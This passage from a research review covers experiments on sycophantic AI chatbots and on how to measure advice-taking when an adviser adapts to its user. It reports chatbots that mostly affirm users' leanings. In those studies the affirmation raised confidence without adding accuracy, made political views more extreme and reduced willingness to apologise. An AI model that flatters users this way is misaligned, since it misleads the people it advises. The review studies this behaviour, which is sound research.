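| No instruction (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group talked to a chatbot that had instructions to praise their thinking but none about choosing sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, which is more than with the default chatbot, although the difference could be due to chance. Praise therefore doesn't seem to be what kept people from finding the rule.

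The study's clearest result is the gap between random sequences and the default chatbot, which is far too large to be luck. But that comparison was exploratory, and the predictions about discovery that Batista and Griffiths registered in advance had weaker support. People whose chatbot confirmed their guess found the rule less often than people whose chatbot contradicted it, but the difference was not significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but for discovery they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a margin twice the default group's entire discovery rate. The registered predictions about confidence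 had much stronger support.

In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This difference is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if the same share of the random group had left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule.

These ratings also allow a rough check of calibration. Confidence in the random group fell by 57 points, so it must have averaged at least 57 at the start. Every group had seen only 2, 4, 6 at that stage, so the default group probably started at a similar level and finished above 60, although only 6% of its members had found the rule. The random group finished at 43 or below, and about 30% of its members had found the rule. Most of the default group's overconfidence therefore came from the first three numbers.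 The chatbot added about 5 points and did not correct it. Every group had a chatbot, so it is unknown whether people would have done better without one.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, reports an experiment that included decisions made without a chatbot. 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, many of them for real money. For example, they estimated a tax bill or decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending a substantial amount or little or nothing.

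Participants then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, with their leaning included in the opening message. Each participant made three or four decisions in each of three conditions: alone, after talking to a baseline chatbot, and after talking to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots used the same two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help users feel confident in their leaning.

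Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned one way with those of people who had leaned the other, to see whether the chats pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the typical spread of choices on that task). The table shows how each chatbot changed this gap and several other measures.

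| Measure | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in error on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Change in certainty on tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Change in certainty on other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
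| Change in confidence that the initial leaning was right | −0.05 | +0.12 |

All changes are in standard deviations, compared with deciding without a chatbot. The three smallest (−0.03, −0.04 and −0.05) could be due to chance, although in a simpler analysis the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.10.

The baseline chatbot clearly took the user's side, yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, significantly in ten. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed any evidence that the gap widened, and that evidence was borderline. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged, so its extra support for the user's leaning cancelled most of the baseline chatbot's effect.

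Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chats despite the slant. More than a third of the baseline chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning, and those are the ones the user is most likely to have overlooked. The data count against several other explanations. If people had rebelled against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moved them further from their leaning, but it moved them less. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result, since the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer. Random choices would also have brought two groups closer together, but they would have increased errors, and errors shrank. Ceiling effects may explain part of the result, because some tasks offered only two options. When the researchers replaced choices on those tasks with people's certainty about the better option, the narrowing fell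 from 0.22 to 0.14.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also wrongly predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this.

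The baseline chatbot was also fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the modified one. This comparison covers only each model's first reply to a new user, and a chatbot that remembers its user or has been talking to them for hours may behave differently.

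### What greater certainty says about calibration

Participants in this experiment became more certain, but this doesn't show whether they became better or worse calibrated. They said how sure they were that their best answer lay within a narrow range around the one they had given. On tasks with a right answer, one could compare their certainty with how often the range contained that answer. Conlon and Schwardmann report the changes in certainty and error, but not this comparison.

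Accuracy and confidence could both rise while calibration gets worse. If people are right 50% of the time and 60% sure before a chat, and right 55% of the time and 70% sure after it, their overconfidence has grown from 10 points to 15. If they had been only 40% sure at first, the same 10-point rise in confidence would have improved their calibration, reducing their underconfidence from 10 points to 5.

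Conlon and Schwardmann take the extra certainty as a sign that people found the chats informative. That is a reasonable reading of how the chats felt, but people can feel informed by bad advice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, the AI's advice was usually wrong, yet people with access to it were about two and a half times as confident as people without it.

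Comparing the two chatbots is more informative. On the tasks without a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty significantly more than the baseline one. On the tasks with a right answer, it improved accuracy by less, if at all, and raised certainty by at least as much. The difference in accuracy is too uncertain to be conclusive, but the results are what we would expect if agreement adds confidence without adding knowledge. The last row of the table also fits this explanation, since the more sycophantic chatbot hardly affected what people chose but made them surer that their initial leaning was right. Human advice that is close to the judge's own estimate has a similar effect.

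### Political opinions

Political opinions seem easier to push to extremes, at least with a chatbot instructed to do so. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views, questioned another's, had no special instructions for a third, and talked with a control group about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

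The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the reverse. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The chatbot without special instructions most resembles everyday use, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found standard models had no effect on attitudes.

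In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only validated the participant or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme participants' views were and how certain they felt, while validation accounted for their enjoyment.

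This matches what the other two studies found. In the number puzzle, the choice of sequences mattered more than praise. Across the thirty decisions, the share of supporting considerations best predicted how people's choices would change, followed by agreement and then flattery. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still entrench a user's opinion by mentioning mainly the evidence that supports it.

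### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either defended or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o.

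In all three experiments, affirmation made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. On a seven-point scale of how far they were in the right, people who had read a supportive reply rated themselves about 1.5 to 2 points higher than those who had read a critical one. In the live chats, the difference was about 1 point, and the difference in willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants with a critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with a supportive one. The effect was no weaker among people told that the advice came from an AI than among those who believed it came from a human.

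These experiments compared two extremes. In the live chats, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, but few people would ever encounter a chatbot like the critical one. The difference between the groups could come from support making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

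In the live chats, nobody knew whether the participant had been at fault, so a stronger belief in being right was not necessarily a mistake. The imagined conflicts are better here because researchers could compare participants' beliefs with an outside verdict.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Another study divided 1,364 participants into four groups, which had a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot talked to it every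 other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more than people with the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, unlike participants in Rathje and colleagues' study.

These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because blame and perspective-taking are different from feeling in the right. They do suggest that much of the effect in such experiments comes from the critical chatbot. In the three-week study, however, participants with the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

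### A donation of real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisers on a decision with real consequences. Participants had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

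The chatbot was more sycophantic than the human advisers. It affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, while they did so in 47%. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That comparison was less fair because most of the human replies came from Reddit, where, as Maier and colleagues point out, people tend to be argumentative.

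Participants also rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But their donations differed little, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, though the results are also compatible with the chatbot having lowered donations by as much as £10.

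The study also contains the ingredients for a rough estimate of the adaptation weight. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70. If we take £97 as its blind estimate and use the £30.40 that people gave without advice to stand in for what users had in mind, then

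λ = (36.70 − 97) / (30.40 − 97) = 0.9

The chatbot's suggested donation had moved about nine tenths of the way to its users' own amounts. This figure is rough, because the chatbot named an amount in fewer than two thirds of conversations, and talking to someone about their own money might have lowered its suggestion even if they had expressed no preference. Not all of this movement is sycophancy, since a donation has no correct size and what the donor wants to give is a legitimate reason for an adviser to suggest less. Human advisers recommended almost the same amount, £35.90, but they came from the same population as the people they advised and started closer to their views.

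### Why the results differ

How harmful an agreeable adviser appears depends mostly on what it is compared with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices were about as far apart with the more sycophantic chatbot as with no chatbot, but it removed most of the benefit they could have had from the baseline chatbot. The one-round model of advice predicts the same pattern, since an adviser that moves part of the way toward the judge's estimate usually removes only part of the benefit of its advice. Batista and Griffiths compared the default chatbot with examples that did not depend on the user's guess, which are close to ideal advice, and found a large loss. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, which shows how much the adviser's stance can matter but not whether people should have avoided the chatbot.

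Special instructions explain some of the remaining differences. The clearest shifts in political attitudes and in views of personal conflicts came from chatbots that researchers had told to take a side, whereas standard models had no effect on political attitudes and brought everyday choices closer together. The number puzzle is an exception. The standard chatbot did as badly there as one set up to confirm people's guesses. This may be partly because the chatbot could help only by giving a sequence that contradicted the user's guess, whereas in a chat about investments, a chatbot that favours the user's side can still mention a risk the user had overlooked. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that supported it.

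The studies also differed in what they measured. Rathje and colleagues asked for opinions and intentions, as did Cheng and colleagues. Maier and colleagues recorded choices that cost people money, as did Conlon and Schwardmann in many of their tasks. A short conversation may change what people say about themselves more easily than what they do. But the studies that involved money also covered different topics, so we can't attribute the difference in results to payment alone. People care more about gun control or a quarrel with a friend than about a forecasting exercise, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to have more influence on questions tied to identity. In their moral tasks, the baseline chatbot's effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although it was not significantly smaller than in their other tasks.

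A chatbot that is told only which way someone is leaning can agree with them and still change their decision. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants was leaning toward keeping most of $1,000 in savings rather than in a stock fund. The baseline chatbot said that this made sense, then asked whether an 80/20 split would feel better, and the participant put $200 in the fund. If the participant had opened with "I'm putting in $50", a chatbot that shifted its advice toward that number could have helped less. People who state a number may therefore do worse with an adaptive adviser than these experiments suggest. None of the experiments compared a chatbot that was given the user's number with an otherwise identical one that wasn't.

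### Do users prefer agreeable advisers?

Studies of what users like appear to conflict even more sharply. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the standard version had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. One group of 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of these versions, and another 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

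| Study | What users encountered | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots | The agreeable ones |
| Cheng and colleagues | A reply that endorsed or condemned their behaviour | The endorsement, which they rated 9 to 15% higher in quality |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, each tried in turn | The sycophantic one (54.6% of 500 people) |
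| Naveed and Fain | An objective, a standard or one of two sycophantic chatbots | Any of the others over the objective one, with no detectable difference between standard and sycophantic |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A standard and a more sycophantic chatbot | The standard one, by a small margin |

The results are consistent with each other if users' approval rises with a chatbot's agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. The first three studies compared an agreeable chatbot with one that was neutral or opposed to the user, and so less agreeable than a standard model. The last two included a standard model, and users did not rate more agreeable chatbots any higher. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. Naveed and Fain had only about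 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed a small preference in either direction.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. But many users don't see agreement as bias. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the donation study, people who felt that their adviser had agreed with them found that adviser less manipulative, whether the adviser was a chatbot or a person.

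Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users trust sycophantic models more and are more willing to use them again. Conlon and Schwardmann see no pressure to increase it, and suggest that companies may already have settled on the amount users like best. These two conclusions are compatible. Naveed and Fain's tests show what a developer would gain and lose by reducing sycophancy. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time and the standard version 59.6%. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy, and they didn't write detectably better emails with it.

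## Why does the usual measure of advice-taking mislead when the adviser adapts?

The weight of advice, w, measures how far a judge moves toward the advice they see. If the adviser has already moved toward the judge, that advice contains less of the adviser's own opinion, but w can stay the same. In the running example, the judge starts at 80, the adviser's blind estimate is 120 and the true value is 110.

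| | Adviser doesn't move (λ = 0) | Adviser moves (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 120 | 96 |
| Final estimate | 92 | 84.8 |
| Weight of advice, w | 12/40 = 0.3 | 4.8/16 = 0.3 |
| Net influence, k | 12/40 = 0.3 | 4.8/40 = 0.12 |
| Final error | 18 | 25.2 |

A researcher who recorded only w would conclude that the judge used both advisers equally. The value of w can even rise while the adviser's influence falls. If the judge had finished at 88 after the adapted advice, w would be 8/16 = 0.5, but k would be only 8/40 = 0.2. A researcher comparing the two advisers by w would then report that people relied more on the adapting adviser, even though it changed their estimates less.

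### When the advice is close to the judge's estimate

People's second estimates vary a little for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as rounding or second thoughts. The formula for w divides this variation by the distance between the advice and the initial estimate. If the variation is typically 4 units, the error it adds to w is typically 0.1 when the advice is 40 units away, 0.25 when it is 16 away, and 2 when it is 2 away. An adviser that moves toward the person's estimate reduces this distance, which makes w less reliable.

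When the advice equals the judge's initial estimate, w is undefined, and researchers have to leave the trial out. Suppose the judge always gives advice a weight of 0.3, and the adviser repeats the judge's estimate on half the questions and gives its blind estimate on the other half. Only the questions with blind estimates count toward w, so it comes out at 0.3, but the average net influence over all the questions is 0.15.

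Researchers also commonly change any w above 1 to 1 and any negative w to 0. Schultze and colleagues did this in their experiments on advice distance, and noted that such values normally make up less than 5% of cases. They should be more common when the advice is close to the initial estimate. Suppose the advice is 2 above the initial estimate, and a judge ignores it but happens to shift up or down by 3. The two possible values of w are 1.5 and −1.5, which average 0. This change makes them 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so the judge appears to have given weight to the advice despite ignoring it.

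Truncation can also hide good judgment. A judge who starts at 80 and realises that the adviser has moved from 120 to 96 might settle on 100, the midpoint between 80 and 120. That gives a w of 1.25, which truncation would reduce to 1, the same value as for someone who copied the advice.

Some definitions also don't distinguish moves toward the advice from moves away from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people rely on AI, defines the weight of advice with absolute values, though its printed formula has the numerator and denominator swapped. With absolute values, a judge who starts at 80 and gets advice of 96 receives the same score for moving to 76 as for moving to 84.

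### What regression can and can't fix

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that ratios like w cause several measurement problems, and propose estimating the weight by regression instead. Rebholz (2023) gives the model, which in this report's terms is

final estimate = ω × advice + (1 − ω) × initial estimate + random error

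The weight ω (omega) can vary with the person, the question and other factors, such as whether the advice comes from an algorithm. Estimating ω doesn't require dividing by the distance between the advice and the initial estimate, which can be tiny, so trials on which the two are equal can stay in the data.

Trials on which the advice equals the initial estimate still contribute nothing to the estimate of ω. In the simplest version, with one weight for everyone, ω is the average of the w values from individual trials, with each trial counting in proportion to the squared distance between the advice and the initial estimate. A trial with advice 40 away from the initial estimate counts about six times as much as one with advice 16 away. This makes the estimate of ω more stable, but it gives the least weight to the trials on which the adviser adapted most.

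The regression also treats the advice as information from outside, independent of the judge. An adaptive adviser breaks this assumption, and in the running example ω is 0.3 whether or not the adviser moves. Replacing the advice with the blind estimate solves the problem:

final estimate = k × blind estimate + (1 − k) × initial estimate + random error

This version estimates net influence directly. For the adviser that repeats the judge's estimate half the time, it gives 0.15 if the blind estimates are equally far from the judge's in both halves.

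An average weight still mixes people who decline advice, adopt it or compromise, however it is calculated. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) separates these responses with a two-stage model. The judge first chooses one of the three, and only a judge who compromises then chooses a weight between 0 and 1.

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to Schultze and colleagues' data and found that judges gave close advice little weight mainly because they declined it outright. An adviser that shifts toward the judge's estimate could therefore change both how many people revise their estimates and how far they revise them.

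The choice of model can also change a study's conclusions. Two groups reanalysed a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore on whether people prefer advice from algorithms. Rebholz and his co-authors found that laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while experts treated the two alike. Himmelstein and Budescu found that both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm.

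Even when advice doesn't adapt to the user, a single experiment can give several estimates of how much people follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, a pension experiment from 2026, the average weight on advice was 0.51 among people who revised their portfolios and 0.41 when the 77 who made no change were counted as zero. A third method compared groups that had received different recommendations, and found that their portfolios differed by about 0.37 times as much as the recommendations did. This last figure measures the causal effect of the advice. The method works because the researchers decided which recommendation each group saw, whereas an adaptive adviser's recommendation depends partly on the participant.

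### Reliance on AI in yes-or-no decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, the closest equivalent of w is the switch fraction. Of all the cases in which the judge and the AI first disagree, it is the share in which the judge switches to the AI's answer. Two related measures also take account of who was right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their definitions, which come from Schemmer et al.:

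- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the judge switches to the right answer, out of those where the judge was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the judge keeps the right answer, out of those where the judge was right and the AI was wrong.

All three measures leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the judge's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers then can't tell whether the judge relied on the AI or kept their own opinion. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance only for cases of disagreement. Excluding agreement makes sense when the AI answers independently, but an adaptive adviser can cause harm by agreeing when it would otherwise have disagreed.

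The earlier example of 1,000 questions shows the problem. The judge and the adviser are each right 70% of the time, and one version of the adviser repeats the judge's answer on a random half of the questions. Suppose that when they disagree, the judge switches 60% of the time if the adviser is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong.

| Measure | Independent adviser | Adviser that repeats the judge half the time |
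|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 420 | 210 |
| Switch fraction | 40% | 40% |
| RAIR | 60% | 60% |
| RSR | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 70% | 70% |
| Final answers that match the advice | 75% | 87% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 78% | 74% |

By repeating the judge's answers, the second adviser halves the judge's improvement in accuracy, but every measure based on disagreements stays the same. The share of final answers that match the advice rises because the adviser is copying the judge, which wrongly suggests that the judge relies more on that adviser.

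This share can also rise for other reasons. When Tsuchiya and Baba increased the number of AI advisers from one to five in a task about predicting reoffending, the share rose from 80% to 85%. Tsuchiya and Baba did not count this as greater reliance because none of the other reliance measures changed significantly.

An older approach does include cases of agreement. It counts reliance as appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. By this definition, a judge who starts with a wrong answer, hears the AI agree and keeps the answer has over-relied on the AI, even if the AI was only repeating the judge's answer.

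Scores of this kind can also rise when people's judgment hasn't improved. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as researchers gave participants more detailed advice and explanations. It rose because participants followed the AI more often and the AI was right 75% of the time, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

Guo and colleagues compare people's results with the best that a perfect reasoner could achieve by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. They measure both from the accuracy of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. This comparison also fails if researchers use the adapted answers. A reasoner who could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right would be right 91% of the time with the independent adviser, 21 points more than the judge alone. With the adviser that repeats the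 judge half the time, the possible gain is only 10.5 points. The judge in the table achieves 40% of the possible gain with either adviser, because the repetition halves both the actual gain and the possible one. Measured against the gain that the blind answers made possible, the judge's share with the repeating adviser falls from 40% to 20%.

Some studies don't ask for an initial answer, so researchers estimate it from people who received no advice, a method described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). If 42% of people without advice disagree with the AI and 25.2% of people with advice do, the advice has removed 16.8 of a possible 42 percentage points of disagreement, or 40%. An adaptive AI may give different people different answers to the same question, but researchers can measure everyone's disagreement against its blind answer. In the example, this gives 40% for the independent adviser and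 20% for the one that repeats the judge, so the result works as a yes-or-no version of k.

### What to report instead

The blind estimate makes better measures possible, and it is much easier to get from an AI than from a person. A human adviser can't forget the judge's number, and one who answers before hearing it may feel committed to that answer afterward. An AI can answer again in a new conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used a similar approach to study how language models take advice. Its baseline was the final answer a model gave when its first answer was hidden and it received no new information.

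One blind run is not enough, because random variation can look like adaptation. Suppose an adviser ignores the judge, but its answers typically vary by 10 from run to run, and its average answer is typically 20 away from the judge's estimate. If researchers use one blind run per question and estimate λ by regression, they will get about 0.2 instead of 0. When the blind run is far from the judge's estimate by chance, the next answer will usually be closer, even though the adviser hasn't adapted. Averaging 25 blind runs reduces the estimate to about 0.01.

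For numerical estimates, a study should report at least four quantities:

| Quantity | Formula for one question |
|---|---|
| Adaptation weight, λ | (advice − blind estimate) / (initial estimate − blind estimate) |
| Weight of advice, w | (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate) |
| Net influence, k | (final estimate − initial estimate) / (blind estimate − initial estimate) |
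| Change in error | distance of final estimate from truth − distance of initial estimate from truth |

The first three are ratios, so estimating them by regression over many questions is safer. In the running example, the change in error is −12 if the adviser doesn't move and −4.8 if it does.

Researchers should also measure k directly instead of multiplying the average w by 1 minus the average λ. Judges may give less weight to advice that is close to their own estimate, which would make the two results differ. Suppose λ is 0 and w is 0.3 on half the questions, while λ is 0.9 and w is 0.16 on the other half. The average k is 0.158, but multiplying the averages gives 0.127.

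None of these four quantities includes confidence. The measure that Soll and colleagues use does, but the calibration gap is simpler:

calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

The study should report the gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) before and after the advice. A judge who is right 70% of the time and 70% confident starts with a gap of 0. If this judge keeps every answer and treats the adviser's agreement or disagreement as independent evidence, the gap stays at 0 with the independent adviser but rises to about 7 percentage points with the adviser that repeats the judge's answer half the time. Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, so researchers should also calculate the gap separately for agreements and disagreements.

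The last quantity covers the cases that the reliance measures leave out:

accuracy after false agreement = right final answers / all cases in which the judge was wrong and the adviser agreed

For numerical estimates, researchers would have to decide in advance how close counts as agreement and how accurate counts as right. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy after false agreement will usually be close to zero, since people have little reason to abandon an answer that the adviser has just supported. Researchers therefore also need to report how often false agreement happens and how often the adviser would have been right without seeing the user's answer.

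In the example, the judge starts with 300 wrong answers. The independent adviser agrees with 90 of them, and the adviser that repeats the judge half the time agrees with 195. In 105 of those 195 cases, its blind answer was right. If the judge had seen the blind answers and switched 60% of the time, as before, they would have corrected 63 of those 105 mistakes.

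## Which experiments could measure the loop between a person and an adaptive AI adviser?

An experiment on an adaptive adviser has to show either what the adviser would have said without the judge's estimate, or how much the adviser's shift toward that estimate matters to the judge. Seven designs can do at least one of these. Researchers have run some of them, though mostly with yes-or-no advice or without human participants. The others are proposals based on the evidence so far.

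| Design | What it isolates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Programmed adviser with λ set at several levels | What the adviser's movement does to the judge | Run with yes-or-no advice; a proposal for numerical estimates |
| 2. Live model asked twice, with and without the judge's estimate | A real model's λ | Run on models alone; a proposal with people |
| 3. Random noise added to the estimate the adviser receives | λ, free of what judge and adviser both know | Proposal |
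| 4. Advice adapted to another participant's estimate | The harm from advice that depends on the judge's own estimate | Proposal |
| 5. Estimate hidden or shown, before or after the advice | The effects of revealing an estimate and of forming one | Run in part with human advice; a proposal with AI |
| 6. Repeated rounds, with and without outcome feedback | How trust and influence change with experience | Run with programmed advisers and chatbots |
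| 7. Chains in which one person's final answer starts the next exchange | Whether errors fade or persist | Related chains run; a proposal with an adaptive adviser |

### Programming how far the adviser moves

With a programmed adviser, the computer draws a blind estimate for each question and moves it toward the judge's initial estimate by a share, λ, that the researchers choose. In the running example, where the judge says 80 and the blind estimate is 120, the advice is 140 if λ is −0.5, 120 if it is 0, 100 if it is 0.5 and 84 if it is 0.9. Because the computer assigns λ at random, λ can't depend on how far apart the judge and adviser started. That distance matters, since *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people moved further toward an AI's ranking when they started further from it, partly because they had more room to move.

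Pescetelli and Yeung programmed advisers in this way for yes-or-no questions, as did Jaquiery and Yeung, who had to exclude 52 of their 416 participants because their confidence ratings varied too little, or were too lopsided, for the computer to base advice on them. Numerical estimates avoid this problem because the computer needs only the judge's number.

Setting λ below zero, so that the adviser exaggerates its disagreement, would test whether this helps people who underuse advice. Two studies come close to this test. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), each task had more than one good option. On the last two tasks, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so it could disagree with everyone without being wrong. Liu and Sinchaisri tested an adviser that shifted its forecast to offset the error of a second AI. Participants'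 final forecasts became more accurate on average, but the adviser was responding to the other AI, not to the participant.

The main weakness of a programmed adviser is that it gives a number without arguments. Jones and colleagues found that a live conversation with a chatbot was substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint stating its answer, so experiments with programmed advisers probably underestimate a chatbot's influence.

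Another difficulty is that changing λ also changes how accurate the advice is. Experimenters can hold accuracy constant by giving some judges advice adapted to their own estimate and others advice adapted to a stranger's estimate of the same quantity. Suppose everyone's initial estimate has a typical error of 10, all errors are unrelated, λ is 0.5 and w is 0.3. The advice then has a typical error of 7.1 in both cases. But the judge's final error is 8.6 with advice adapted to their own estimate and 7.3 with advice adapted to the stranger's, which adds a third person's knowledge. The difference comes entirely from the judge's own error being repeated in the advice. This design works less well if participants share the same misconceptions. It also suits numbers better than conversation, because a reply written to one person may make little sense to another.

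### Asking a live model twice

With a real model, the computer can request two replies, one with the judge's estimate in the prompt and one without, and show the judge one of them at random. The researchers then know how far the estimate moved the model's advice and can compare how people use each version.

Researchers have made this comparison many times on models alone, as with BASIL's prompts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave models forecasting questions with and without the average human forecast, and found that including it did not measurably improve their forecasts. *SWAY* instead compares prompts in which the user takes opposite positions. For numerical estimates, this approach does not need the blind estimate. If the adviser in the running example answers 96 to a user who says 80 and 108 to one who says 100, λ is 12/20 = 0.6. The calculation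 assumes that the model moves equally readily in both directions, but GPT-5.4 did not when rating moral scenarios.

Researchers also have to show that the two replies don't differ just by chance. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models what share of its financial assets each of 800 real households should hold in stocks. They changed only the household's stated willingness to take risks, using two answers that the same person had given in 2007 and 2009. When the two answers differed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they sent an identical prompt twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

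Longer conversations are harder to match because each message a person sends depends on the reply they have just read. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also analysed the chatbot's first replies to standard opening messages. The chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if the opening message leaned the same way, compared with 29 points over whole conversations. Most of the slant was thus present before participants could respond to the chatbot.

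### Adding noise to the judge's estimate

A judge and an adviser usually know some of the same things, so their estimates are correlated even if neither sees the other's. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 20 across questions, and the judge and adviser make independent errors that are typically about 10. A regression of the advice on the judge's estimate would then have a slope of 0.8 (400/500) even if the adviser didn't shift toward the judge at all (λ = 0).

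Random noise removes this problem. Before passing the judge's estimate to the adviser, the computer adds a random number, u:

advice = (1 − λ) × blind estimate + λ × (initial estimate + u)

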